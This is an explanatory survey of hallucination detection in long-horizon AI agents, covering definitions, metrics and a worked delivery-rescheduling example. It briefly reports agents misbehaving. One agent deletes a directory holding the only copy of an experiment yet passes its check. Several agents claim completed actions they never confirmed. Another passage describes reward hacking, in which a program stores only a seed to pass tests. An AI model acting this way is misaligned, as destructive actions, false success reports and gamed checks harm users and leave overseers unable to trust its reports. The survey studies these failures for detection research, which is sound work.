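# Detecting hallucinations in foundation models that act as agents over long tasks

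## How agents act over many steps, and what a detector has to find

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train on very large and varied data so that they can later adapt it to many tasks. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making*, credit the term to Bommasani and colleagues. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the most familiar kind. They sometimes produce statements that sound right but are false or unsupported by the information they were given. Researchers call this hallucination, though they disagree about what the word covers. Much of the earlier research dealt with single answers, where a checker compares the model's reply to a question with a source. Foundation models now also do jobs that take dozens or hundreds of steps, such as repairing software or handling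 a refund, and a false statement early in the job can affect every later step.

### The loop of thought, action and observation

An agent is a foundation model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until the task ends. Most agents act through tools, which are ordinary programs (a search engine, a booking system, a command line) that the model can start by writing a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as the name of a tool paired with the arguments to pass to it. Software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

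*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual form of the loop. Before it acts, the model writes a thought, a passage of free text in which it may split the task into parts, note what a search returned or revise its plan. Then it issues an action, and the environment returns an observation. A thought changes only the context, the text the model works from, while an action can also change the outside world.

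A step is one round of thought, action and observation, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, finds that the field is converging on the trajectory as its unit of analysis. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected runs that averaged 28 steps in software repair and 33 in terminal work, with the longest reaching 200.

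### What the agent cannot see

Researchers often describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state that the agent cannot see directly. Zhou and colleagues include in this hidden state what the user wants, how each tool actually behaves and whether each service is running properly. The agent gets an observation, which shows only part of the state, and chooses an action. The action may move the world into a new state, which is called a transition.

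Transitions can fail even when the agent makes no mistake. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) give the example of a command to turn off the lights that works 90% of the time and fails the other 10% because of a slow network or a system error. After sending the command, the agent does not yet know whether it worked, so it has to act on what Lin and colleagues call a belief state, its own picture of the world, and update that picture as observations come in.

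For example, a customer asks an agent to move a delivery from Wednesday to Friday and confirm the change. The agent calls the rescheduling tool and then writes to the customer. This can go in four ways.

| Variant | What the tool returns | What the agent tells the customer | Delivery day in the company's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | a timeout | moved to Friday | Wednesday |
| (b) | "success", falsely | moved to Friday | Wednesday |
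| (c) | confirmation of Friday | moved to Thursday | Friday |
| (d) | a timeout | moved to Friday | Friday |

A timeout means that the software waited a set time for a reply and none came. The request may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply got lost. This is the only difference between (a) and (d), and the agent cannot see it. In *AgentRobustBench*, the test harness answers the agent's first tool call with a timeout message or another error, and an agent that tries again with the right tool gets full credit. Retrying is a good choice for a delivery date in both cases, since setting Friday twice does no harm. If the call had been a payment, retrying after a lost reply could have charged the customer twice. The sensible next step depends on whether the first request went through, which the observation doesn't show, and often the agent can only find out by taking another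 action, such as looking up the order.

### Why long runs are harder to check than single answers

Long tasks are hard partly because they give an agent more chances to go wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a deliberately simple model: each step is correct with probability *p*, steps are independent, and no mistake can be corrected. The chance of completing *t* steps without error is then *p* to the power *t*. If *p* is 99%, that chance is about 74% for 30 steps and 13% for 200. The success rate falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, so a model that is right 99% of the time per step has a 50% chance of getting through about 69 steps without error, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of getting through about 693.

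Real agents break both assumptions. They sometimes repair their mistakes, which helps, and their steps are not independent, which mostly hurts. Sinha and colleagues tested this dependence by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models did worse when the record contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. However, accuracy held steady for the Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before each answer, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) restates both findings as the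 starting point for its own tests.

This is encouraging, but it covers one toy task and models from 2025, and it removes only one of two routes by which an early error spreads. Sinha and colleagues studied the route in which a model becomes more error-prone because its context is full of errors. In the other, the model works correctly from a wrong premise. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a run in which the agent misdefines three regions, X, Y and Z, in its first step. The wrong definitions pass into the arguments of a Python call and from there into the final answer. Inspecting only the Python call would show nothing wrong with how it ran. Careful reasoning at a later step doesn't help if that step accepts the earlier one without checking it. The combined effect of the two routes looks large in real runs. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next one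 roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

A run can end well and still contain a bad step. One agent in the collection of Rahman and colleagues got a message that its disk was full, deleted the largest directory it could find, and went on to finish its project. The run passed its check, even though the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service work under regulation, calls such a case a "false-pass", meaning that the final business state is right but the run fails a check of how the agent got there.

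Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs by three models in simulated airline and retail service and judged that 27% to 78% of the reported successes hid some violation. This range should not be taken as a rate of hallucination, because the violations include broken company policies and ignored customer wishes as well as invented facts. GPT-5 was also both the judge for these questions and one of the three models tested, although the researchers reviewed 131 cases by hand. In 2022, Yao and colleagues checked 50 of their agent's correct answers by hand and found that 6% rested on hallucinated reasoning or facts. Their agent was answering questions with a small Wikipedia tool, so less could go wrong unseen. In the delivery example, (c) would pass an automatic check of the company's records even though the customer will wait at home on the wrong day.

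### Detection, localization and attribution

Catching hallucinations in a trajectory can involve three tasks, each harder than the last. Detection is deciding whether a run or step contains a hallucination. Localization is identifying the step where the hallucination or first mistake occurs. Attribution is identifying that step and explaining the cause. In the run with the three regions, flagging the run is detection, naming step 1 is localization, and adding that step 1 matched X, Y and Z with the wrong regions is attribution.

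Studies define the tasks differently. For detection over a whole run, *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of industrial workflows, counts a run as hallucinated if at least one of its steps is. Liu and colleagues instead compare the final answer with the known correct one, so they count a run as clean if it reaches the right answer, even if it relied on an invented fact.

If one flagged step is enough to flag a whole run, false alarms become more likely as runs get longer, so a detector that seems excellent on single steps can be useless on long runs. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean steps, independently of one another, will raise at least one false alarm in about 26% of clean 30-step runs and about 87% of clean 200-step runs.

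Localization also needs a rule, because a bad run often contains several bad steps. Liu and colleagues choose the earliest step that, if replaced with its correct version, would lead to a right answer when the rest of the run is played out again. Rahman and colleagues choose the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point and that led away from any path to a solution. The two rules will often pick the same step, but they can differ when an agent errs early, recovers and then errs again. Rahman and colleagues would still choose the early error, but correcting it may not fix the final answer, in which case Liu and colleagues would choose a later step.

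### How researchers score a detector

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 50 contain a hallucination, and a detector flags 40 of those along with 95 of the 950 clean runs.

- Recall is the share of hallucinated runs that the detector flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs that it flags: 95 of 950, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that really are hallucinated: 40 of 135, or about 30%.
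- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%.
- F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), here about 0.43. It is high only when both are.

Accuracy is misleading when hallucinations are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on these runs. Precision depends heavily on the share of runs that contain hallucinations. A detector with 30% precision on these runs would have 89% precision on a set of 500 hallucinated runs and 500 clean ones. Benchmarks tend to contain a much higher share of faulty runs than a working system would produce, so their precision figures rarely carry over to such a system. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, report a best detection accuracy of 72.4% on English-language agent runs with planted errors. They give half a point for the verdict "uncertain",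 so a detector that always gave that verdict would score 50%, and the 72.4% is best compared with that baseline.

High recall can also mislead, because a detector can achieve it by flagging nearly every run. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk, wrote a script that handles every case correctly, and planted one fault at a time in its runs. Two language models then judged the runs. The smaller model caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 clean runs. Because 300 of the 400 test runs were faulty, its precision was still about 75% and its F1 about 0.85, which would look respectable on their own. Mohammadi instead pairs each faulty run with the clean run it came from and subtracts the flag rate on clean runs from the flag rate on faulty ones. On this measure the smaller model scores about zero, and the larger one, told to check each step, scores 0.83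 out of 1. The testbed is small and its faults are artificial, but the problem with recall and F1 does not depend on either.

The usual score for localization is exact match, which counts a detector as correct only if it names the right step. The percentage depends on which faults are counted. Mohammadi's larger model named the right step in 84% of the faults it had detected, but in 72% of all faults, since it could not locate those it had missed. Run length also matters, because a random guess is right one time in six on a six-step run and one time in 200 on the longest runs that Rahman and colleagues collected.

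### What a detector has to work with

Chakraborty and colleagues sort detectors by how much access they have to the model. Black-box detectors have only the text. Grey-box detectors also have token probabilities, which show how strongly the model favoured each word or word fragment over the alternatives. White-box detectors also have hidden states, the internal activations from which the model computes those probabilities. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) takes a grey-box approach, using token probabilities to compute uncertainty scores for every step of an agent's run. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses hidden states to judge each step, but it covers long written reasoning, not tool use. Many companies that sell access to their models release neither probabilities nor hidden states, so outsiders who study those models have only the text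 to work with.

Which text the judge sees also matters. Mohammadi gave one judge only the customer's request and the final reply. For faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, this judge flagged the faulty run exactly as often as the matching clean run, because its input was the same in both. Similarly, a judge that saw only the agent's message about the delivery couldn't tell (a), (b) and (d) apart, because the customer is told "Friday" in all three.

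The full trajectory separates some of these variants. It shows the mismatch between Friday and Thursday in (c), and it shows that the agent in (a) and (d) announced success after a timeout. But it does not separate (a) from (d), because the two trajectories are word for word the same. Deeper levels of access don't help either, since the same model with the same input and output text has the same token probabilities and hidden states. Variant (b) also looks exactly like a run in which the tool's output was correct. To learn which day the van will come, a detector has to check the delivery records, which are outside the trajectory.

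## Competing definitions of hallucination in agents

A detector needs the delivery records if a hallucination is defined as a false statement, because only those records distinguish (a) from (d). If a hallucination is defined as a statement that the agent had no good evidence for, the trajectory is enough, and (a) and (d) count equally as hallucinations. Researchers have proposed both kinds of definition, and the disagreement predates agents.

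### What agent researchers inherited from text generation

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to machine translation, where Lee and colleagues used it in 2019 for translations unrelated to the source text. Maynez and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to automatic summaries, counting any part of a summary that the original article did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. As language models improved, the term also came to cover false statements about the world, whether or not the model was given a source text.

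These two uses can conflict. In an example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues, a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and the question of where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not, because the reply is true.

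The two standards are usually called factuality and faithfulness. Lin and colleagues describe a factuality hallucination as a discrepancy between the output and verifiable facts, and a faithfulness hallucination as a departure from the user's original input. Work on agents often extends "input" to cover everything in the context, including tool outputs. An output that is faithful to an accurate source is usually also factual, but an agent's sources are tools that can fail. In (b) the agent repeats a false tool output, so its message is faithful but not factual. In (d) it announces a success that it never observed, which makes the message unfaithful even though it is true.

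A second inherited pair of terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", is used less consistently. In the sense that Ji and colleagues made standard in 2023, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted by it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "extrinsic" for content unfaithful to external, verifiable information, and reports that another benchmark, HalluLens, uses it for content inconsistent with the model's training data. The message in (d) is extrinsic in the first sense but not in the second, because it is true. The message in (b) is extrinsic only in the second sense. The HalluLens sense hardly applies to either, since a model's training data would contain nothing about this customer's parcel. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported rate of "extrinsic hallucination" without knowing which sense the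 study used.

### Five definitions and the tasks behind them

Chakraborty and colleagues define hallucination for robots, self-driving cars and other systems that make decisions. A robot's planner often has no source text to be faithful to, but its designers have a list of actions the machine can carry out and preferences such as finishing in as few actions as possible. They therefore define a hallucination as an output whose wording could pass as plausible but that "conflicts with constraints or deviates from desired behavior in actual deployment" or has nothing to do with the task.

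One definition of hallucination uses four properties that a developer can measure. Compliance means meeting hard constraints. Desirability means trying to meet soft constraints, which a cost or reward function scores. Relevancy means staying within a set of topics, and plausibility means resembling normal outputs in wording. Developers choose which properties to apply and how to measure them, so the definition fits almost any system but is very broad. If a question-answering system is supposed to have an informative tone, a correct but sarcastic answer can count as a hallucination. A suggestion of music to go with a pasta recipe can also count as one.

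The plausibility condition reflects a common view that hallucinations are dangerous because they look right, but not everyone requires it. *Agentic AI in the Wild*, an abstract by Chrysos, Li and colleagues for a workshop on agents, includes "semantically implausible" outputs in its description of hallucination.

Lin and colleagues had a different job, which was to organise more than 200 papers about agents. They define agent hallucinations as fictitious or erroneous operations that stem from overconfident behaviour, and sort them by the stage of the agent's work at which they occur:

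- Reasoning hallucinations are plans that look plausible but are illogical or unsupported.
- Execution hallucinations are claims to have completed part of the work when it did not actually happen. This type also covers invented tools and made-up arguments.
- Perception hallucinations are internal observations that differ significantly from the real environment.
- Memorization hallucinations come from relying on stored information that is outdated, fabricated or mixed up.
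- Communication hallucinations are inaccurate or invented messages between agents that work together.

Classifying hallucinations by cause helps to find the part of a system that needs repair, but it is less useful for deciding whether something is a hallucination. Lin and colleagues describe agent hallucinations as "endogenous", meaning that they often arise within the agent's own processes. Yet the eighteen causes they list include vague user instructions, poor tool documentation and faulty cameras, all of which come from outside the model.

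*MIRAGE-Bench* covers agents that operate websites, office software and code repositories. Many different next actions may be acceptable in these settings, so a benchmark cannot easily list all the right ones, but a judge can compare the agent's action with the information the agent had. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a hallucination as an action that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or the agent's observations of the environment. In one of their cases, an agent had to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent carried on as if it had switched and sent Mark's password to Mike.

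Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. An agent that clicks on a button that isn't on the page has hallucinated, but one that presses a random button because it doesn't know the software has only acted wrongly.

Liu, Yang and colleagues, who built *AgentHallu*, mostly started from questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics, science and general knowledge. They count a run as hallucinated when its result differs from the reference answer. They apply this rule only to runs that end in a coherent and seemingly plausible answer, and they discarded runs that stopped without one, for example at a turn limit. Any mistake that makes the answer wrong can therefore be the source of a hallucination, including an arithmetic slip or a badly worded search. One of their categories consists of incorrect messages from the user.

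The fifth definition is an attempt to find the structure behind the others. Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that anyone who calls an output a hallucination has already made three choices, usually without stating them:

- The reference world *W* is whatever the evaluator treats as the truth, such as an article, a database or the state of a simulator. Formally it consists of possible states, possible interaction histories and rules about which combinations are allowed.
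- The view function *V* determines which part of that world the model can see.
- The conflict policy *P* determines which source wins when two disagree.

The evaluator splits the output into separate claims, and *W* and *P* together determine whether each claim is true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. In one example, an agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment form, but the page has only the buttons "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and the agent tries to click a Submit button anyway. The page's code is the reference world, so the implied claim that a Submit button exists is false and the agent has hallucinated. If the agent had read the page correctly but pressed "Cancel" through poor judgment, Liu, Gangal and colleagues would call that a planning error instead.

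### Verdicts on the four deliveries

Applying three of the definitions to the delivery example requires further assumptions. For the table, these are that developers using the first definition require the agent's messages to match the company's records, that the "result" of a run under *AgentHallu* is the delivery day in those records, and that the same records are the reference world of the unified definition.

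| Definition | (a) Timeout; told Friday; records show Wednesday | (b) False "success"; told Friday; records show Wednesday | (c) Friday confirmed; told Thursday; records show Friday | (d) Timeout; told Friday; records show Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Yes: the message conflicts with the records | Yes: the message conflicts with the records | Yes: the message conflicts with the records | No: the message matches the records |
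| Lin and colleagues | Yes: the agent reports work that did not happen | Unclear: the work did not happen, but the error began in the tool | Yes: the agent misread or misreported a correct output | Unclear: the agent is overconfident, but the work did happen |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes: the agent observed no success | No: the message follows the observation | Yes: the message contradicts the observation | Yes, for the same reason as (a), unless a hallucination must also lead to a bad outcome |
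| *AgentHallu* | Yes: the delivery is on the wrong day | Yes: the delivery is on the wrong day | No: the delivery is on the right day | No: the delivery is on the right day |
| Liu, Gangal and colleagues | Yes: "moved to Friday" is false | Yes: "moved to Friday" is false | Yes: "moved to Thursday" is false | No: "moved to Friday" is true |

Only (a) is classified the same way under all five definitions. Variants (b) and (d) separate the definitions based on the state of the world from the one based on the agent's evidence. *MIRAGE-Bench* does not count (b) as a hallucination, because the agent had no reason to doubt the tool, but it does count (d), because the agent had no reason to believe that the change had gone through.

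The verdict on (d) also reveals a small inconsistency in *MIRAGE-Bench*. Zhang and colleagues describe wrong actions as ones that lead to an unwanted or failed outcome, but the outcome in (d) is exactly what the customer wanted. If hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong ones, (d) cannot be a hallucinated action. In practice, though, they flag unsupported claims without checking whether they come true. In another of their cases, a colleague asks an agent a question that its instructions do not cover. The agent answers "1-2 weeks" with no support in its context, and they count the answer as a hallucination. By that standard, (d) is also a hallucination.

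The assumptions behind the table matter at least as much as the choice of definition. Suppose developers using the definition by Chakraborty and colleagues replace the rule about records with a rule that the agent may announce a change only after a tool has confirmed it. The agent then hallucinates in (a), (c) and (d), but not in (b). Developers who imposed both rules would flag all four variants. Under *AgentHallu*, if the agent's reply is treated as the result and "moved to Friday" is the reference answer, only (c) is a hallucination, which reverses three of the four verdicts in the *AgentHallu* row.

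The unified definition is just as sensitive to these choices. If the tool outputs are the reference world, the claim in (b) becomes true. The claims in (a) and (d) become unknown, since a timeout shows neither success nor failure, and unknown claims are not hallucinations, so only (c) still counts as one. An evaluator could add a rule that the tool outputs are a complete account of what happened, so anything missing from them did not happen. Liu, Gangal and colleagues treat the source article this way in their news summary example. Under that rule, (a), (c) and (d) are hallucinations and (b) is not.

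### Why hallucination rates from two benchmarks cannot be compared

A hypothetical delivery company shows how much this affects the numbers. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 are like (a), 10 like (b), 5 like (c) and 80 like (d), and the other 885 have no problem. Cases like (d) are common because, in this example, most requests go through even when the reply gets lost.

The same model, tools and runs can have different hallucination rates depending on the definition. The rate is 3.5% if a hallucination is a message that conflicts with the records, and 10.5% if it is a message that the tool outputs do not support. If only the agent's reply counts, and the reference answer is "moved to Friday", the rate is 0.5%.

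The company then changes its agent so that, after every timeout, it looks up the order and retries if necessary. This eliminates (a) and (d). The hallucination rate falls by 57% under the first definition (from 3.5% to 1.5%) and by 95% under the second (from 10.5% to 0.5%), but doesn't change under the third. So even a claim such as "our method cuts hallucinations by half" is unclear unless the definition is given, a problem that Liu, Gangal and colleagues also raise.

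Published benchmarks also draw the line between hallucination and other errors in different places. *MIRAGE-Bench* and *HalluClear* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, both count it as hallucination when an agent ignores part of its instructions. The unified definition treats the same behaviour as a failure to follow instructions if the agent's picture of the world was right. *AgentHallu* includes unnecessary tool calls in one of its hallucination categories, while the unified definition would usually class them as planning errors.

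The units and the test material differ too. *MIRAGE-Bench* scores single actions in situations chosen because they tend to trigger hallucinations, so its rates show how often a model fails at difficult moments. *AgentHallu* labels whole runs after removing those without a plausible answer, so its rates depend on which runs were kept. Neither benchmark estimates how often an agent hallucinates in ordinary use, and a rate from one can't be converted into a rate from the other. Comparing two models on the same benchmark is much more reliable because the definition and the material stay fixed.

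### Weighing the unified definition

The unified definition is useful mainly because it makes these choices visible. When a benchmark states its reference world, view function and conflict policy, readers can work out what its labels mean, as the delivery example shows. The definition also helps when the reference world is a simulator or a game, because a program can then label every claim without human help. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this principle.

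However, the definition leaves open which reference world to use. Liu, Gangal and colleagues accept this and ask only that evaluators state their choice. That seems reasonable, because different people need different answers. The customer wants to know when the parcel will come, so the company's records are the right reference. An engineer who has to decide whether to retrain the model or repair the tool needs to know whether the agent's message fitted what it had seen, so the tool outputs are more informative. But two researchers can both adopt the definition and still disagree about (b), so it does not settle disagreements of the kind in the table.

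The view function describes what the model could see, but it doesn't affect the verdict, which depends only on whether a claim is false in the reference world. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers a question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature from memory and gets it wrong. The view is empty, but the answer still counts as a hallucination. Ignoring the view causes little trouble for questions about published facts. For agents, it means that if the records are the reference world, the agent in (b) hallucinates even though it reported exactly what it saw. The alternative is to judge each step by the agent's information state, meaning everything it has been given and has observed so far.

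The unified definition is meant to cover the earlier ones, but it also has difficulty with unsupported claims. Maynez and colleagues counted unsupported passages in summaries as hallucinations even when they were true. Under the unified definition, such passages are unknown, and so not hallucinations, unless the evaluator adds the rule that the source is complete, which makes any claim missing from it false. This rule works well for a news summary but is awkward for an agent, because tool outputs are not a complete account of the world. In (d), the rule would count the claim that the delivery has moved as false, although it is true.

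The formal test also does not fully match the idea behind the definition. Liu, Gangal and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that shows in the output, and they distinguish it from incentive errors, in which a model may be uncertain but has learned to sound confident. The test uses only the output, so it flags a false claim whatever produced it. The agent in (a) could have given the customer the same sentence because it misread the timeout as a success or because its training rewarded confident reports of finished work.

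*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes hallucination from reward hacking in a similar way for agents that write software. An agent hallucinates when it adds a requirement that nobody asked for or makes a false assumption about its environment, such as relying on a compression tool that does not exist. Reward hacking means exploiting a gap in the checks that score the agent. In the paper's example, a program should store a set of values but stores only the seed from which it can regenerate them. It passes because the requirement to store the values was missing. These cases are easy to classify, but the agent in (a) is not easy to classify without evidence about how the model came to produce its message.

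Other researchers treat confidence as central to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that some errors are unavoidable and become hallucinations because training gives models no credit for answering "I don't know". Liu, Gangal and colleagues reply that an agent that wrongly believes a page has no Submit button can admit its uncertainty and still fail the task. This is correct, but by their own definition such an agent has not hallucinated. Their example concerns competence and leaves the claim about confidence largely intact. Their framework also covers hedged statements such as "The delivery is probably on Friday" only if the agent gives a figure that someone could check, such as a 70% chance. This is a serious omission for agents, because a hedged message is often the right response to a timeout.

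### One broad term or several narrow ones

Some researchers doubt that a general definition helps with detection. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, recommend looking for "specific, clearly defined sub-hallucinations" instead. One could test, for example, whether a model has learned anything about the person or thing it is writing about, or whether it is relying on its memory when it should be using the text it was given.

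Dubanowska and colleagues base their case on tests of detectors that use a model's internal states. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On RAGTruth, a dataset of model outputs in which people marked the hallucinations, a leading detector reached about 0.75 for answers from one Llama 2 model. But RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and the model hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its news summaries. A trivial rule they wrote, which flagged every business description and nothing else, reached 0.71. When they took detectors fitted to RAGTruth and tested them on a different set of reading-comprehension questions, overall AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55.

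These results are good evidence that the detectors had learned features of the dataset, but weaker evidence that the broad category caused the problem. Detectors fitted only to the question-answering part of RAGTruth also did little better than chance on the new questions, although both sets involve answering a question from a passage, so narrowing the task was not enough. Narrowing the type of error might work better, but Dubanowska and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments covered single answers from fairly small models, not agents.

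Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, take a middle position by keeping "hallucination" as the general term but restricting it to confident errors. They divide these errors by whether the model can get the answer right at all. The test is to ask the same question with different wording, instructions or text-generation settings, without adding information. If any variation produces a correct answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from psychology, where people who know the story of Noah still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If no variation produces a correct answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a "confabulation".

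The division seems useful in practice. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods on two models, the correction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, and the detection methods flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. The researchers also examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

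This scheme does not fit agents well. Suppose someone rewords the request in (a) and the agent now admits that it could not confirm the change. No version gives the correct answer, Wednesday, because the agent cannot know it without another tool call. Under the formal rule of Kim and colleagues, a single expression of uncertainty in any version then makes the case "uncertain" rather than a hallucination. Yet the customer received a confident, false message in response to the original request. The label describes what the model can do across many versions of a question, but someone monitoring an agent has to judge the message it sent.

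Agent researchers have also proposed sub-types based on what the error is about. *HalluClear* has eight, grouped under perception and reasoning, including misjudging the overall state of a screen, seeing a button that isn't there and mistaking what a button does. Several often occur together, which makes the labels ambiguous, according to the study. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of business-software tasks, gives a judge a list that includes invented parameters, false claims that a task is complete, claims of actions that do not appear in the trajectory, and nonexistent tools or capabilities.

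Narrow labels like these are easier to check because each has its own source of truth. A judge only has to search the trajectory to find out whether an agent took an action, for example. But the labels still need boundaries. *Agent-Diff* limits false claims of completion to cases where the evidence shows the task was not completed, and it separates hallucinations from "assumption errors", in which the agent guesses without checking. A timeout doesn't show that the task failed. The agents in (a) and (d) therefore seem to have made assumption errors, and the agent in (b) no error, so only (c) would be a hallucination.

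For the delivery company, three checks would be more useful than a single verdict. The first would test whether the agent's message contradicts a tool output, and would flag only (c). The second would test whether the agent reported success without receiving confirmation, and would flag (a) and (d). The third would compare the message with the company's records, and would flag (a), (b) and (c). Because each variant fails a different combination of checks, the company could also use the results to work out what to fix.

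## When a wrong step is the environment's doing

In (b), the agent tells the customer something false, but a careful employee who saw the same "success" message would have said it too. In April 2026, *HalluClear* formalized the idea of judging an agent only by what it could have known.

### An action judged on the information state

The definition starts from the agent's information state, which for a phone or computer agent consists of the user's instruction, the current screenshot and the history of earlier screens and actions. In slightly simplified notation, an action *a* is "δ-hallucinated" on an information state *s* if both of these conditions hold:

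- π(*a* | *s*) > π(*b* | *s*)
- *Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) > δ

Here π is the agent's policy, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* when its information state is *s*. The best action given *s* is *b*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected score of the whole run if the agent takes *a* now and afterwards acts as well as anyone could with the same information. The tolerance δ is positive and allows for small misjudgements.

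The agent hallucinates if it prefers an action over the best one when that action is more than δ worse on average. Because *Q* assumes the best possible actions afterwards, the agent's later mistakes do not count against the current step.

The delivery example illustrates this with made-up numbers. Telling the customer the delivery has moved is worth 1 if it is true and −4 if it is false. Looking up the order first is worth 0.9, a little less than a true report because it takes an extra call. The tolerance δ is 0.5.

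Suppose the request went through in 60% of timeouts. Reporting success straight after a timeout is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1.0, which is 1.9 less than the 0.9 for checking, so an agent that prefers to report has hallucinated. If the tool's "success" message is right 99% of the time, reporting after such a message is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−4) = 0.95, which is more than checking. Since reporting is the best action, it can't be a hallucination, even in the 1% of cases where the message is false.

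| Variant | What the agent sees | Value of its report | Value of the best action | Gap | δ-hallucinated, if the agent preferred it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | a timeout | −1.0 | 0.9 (check first) | 1.9 | Yes |
| (b) | "success", falsely | 0.95 | 0.95 (report Friday) | 0 | No |
| (c) | confirmation of Friday | about −4 | 0.95 (report Friday) | about 4.95 | Yes |
| (d) | a timeout | −1.0 | 0.9 (check first) | 1.9 | Yes |

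Variants (a) and (d) must get the same verdict because both conditions depend only on the information state and the action, which are identical in the two variants. The delivery day in the company's records does not enter the formula. For the same reason, (b) gets the same verdict as a run in which the "success" message was true. The definition also avoids the difficulty that *MIRAGE-Bench* had with (d), where an unsupported claim led to a good outcome. It averages over every situation that could produce a timeout, so a lucky guess is still a hallucination.

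If *p* is the probability that the change went through, reporting it is worth 5*p* − 4. Reporting is the best action when *p* is above 98% and a hallucination when *p* is below 88%. Between those values, reporting is a mistake, but one small enough that the tolerance keeps it from counting as a hallucination.

### Perceptual aliasing and the all-knowing policy

Benchmarks often compare an agent's action with a recorded correct one, but whoever recorded it may have known more than the agent did. *HalluClear* describes this as a comparison with an all-knowing policy that sees a "privileged" state, which might include the code behind a web page or a replay of how the run turned out.

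The best all-knowing policy can never do worse than the best ordinary policy, because it could always ignore its extra information and act like the ordinary one. An ordinary policy must act the same way in any two situations that look the same to it. It does worse than the all-knowing policy when two such situations require different actions, a condition known as perceptual aliasing. Browser cookies can cause this because they may affect what happens after a click without appearing on the screen.

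After the timeout in (d), an all-knowing agent would report at once and score 1. After the timeout in (a), it would have to fix the delivery first, which is worth perhaps 0.9. Its average over all timeouts is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, while the best an ordinary agent can do is 0.9. The ordinary agent loses the other 0.06 because it can't see the records. Retraining the model cannot recover this loss, although a tool with clearer error messages might. If an agent reports straight away, it loses a further 1.9 through its own error.

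A benchmark that scores agents against the all-knowing policy mixes these two losses. Rahman and colleagues avoid this by labeling each step based on the evidence the agent had at that point.

### What the formula leaves open

Whether a report is classed as a hallucination depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. If a false report were worth 0 instead of −4, reporting after a timeout would be worth 0.6, only 0.3 less than checking, so the same report on the same evidence would no longer be a hallucination. If a false report were worth −100, even repeating a "success" message that is 99% reliable would be worth −0.01, and the agent in (b) would have hallucinated. This is a sensible way to decide when an agent should double-check a large payment, but most people mean something rather different by hallucination.

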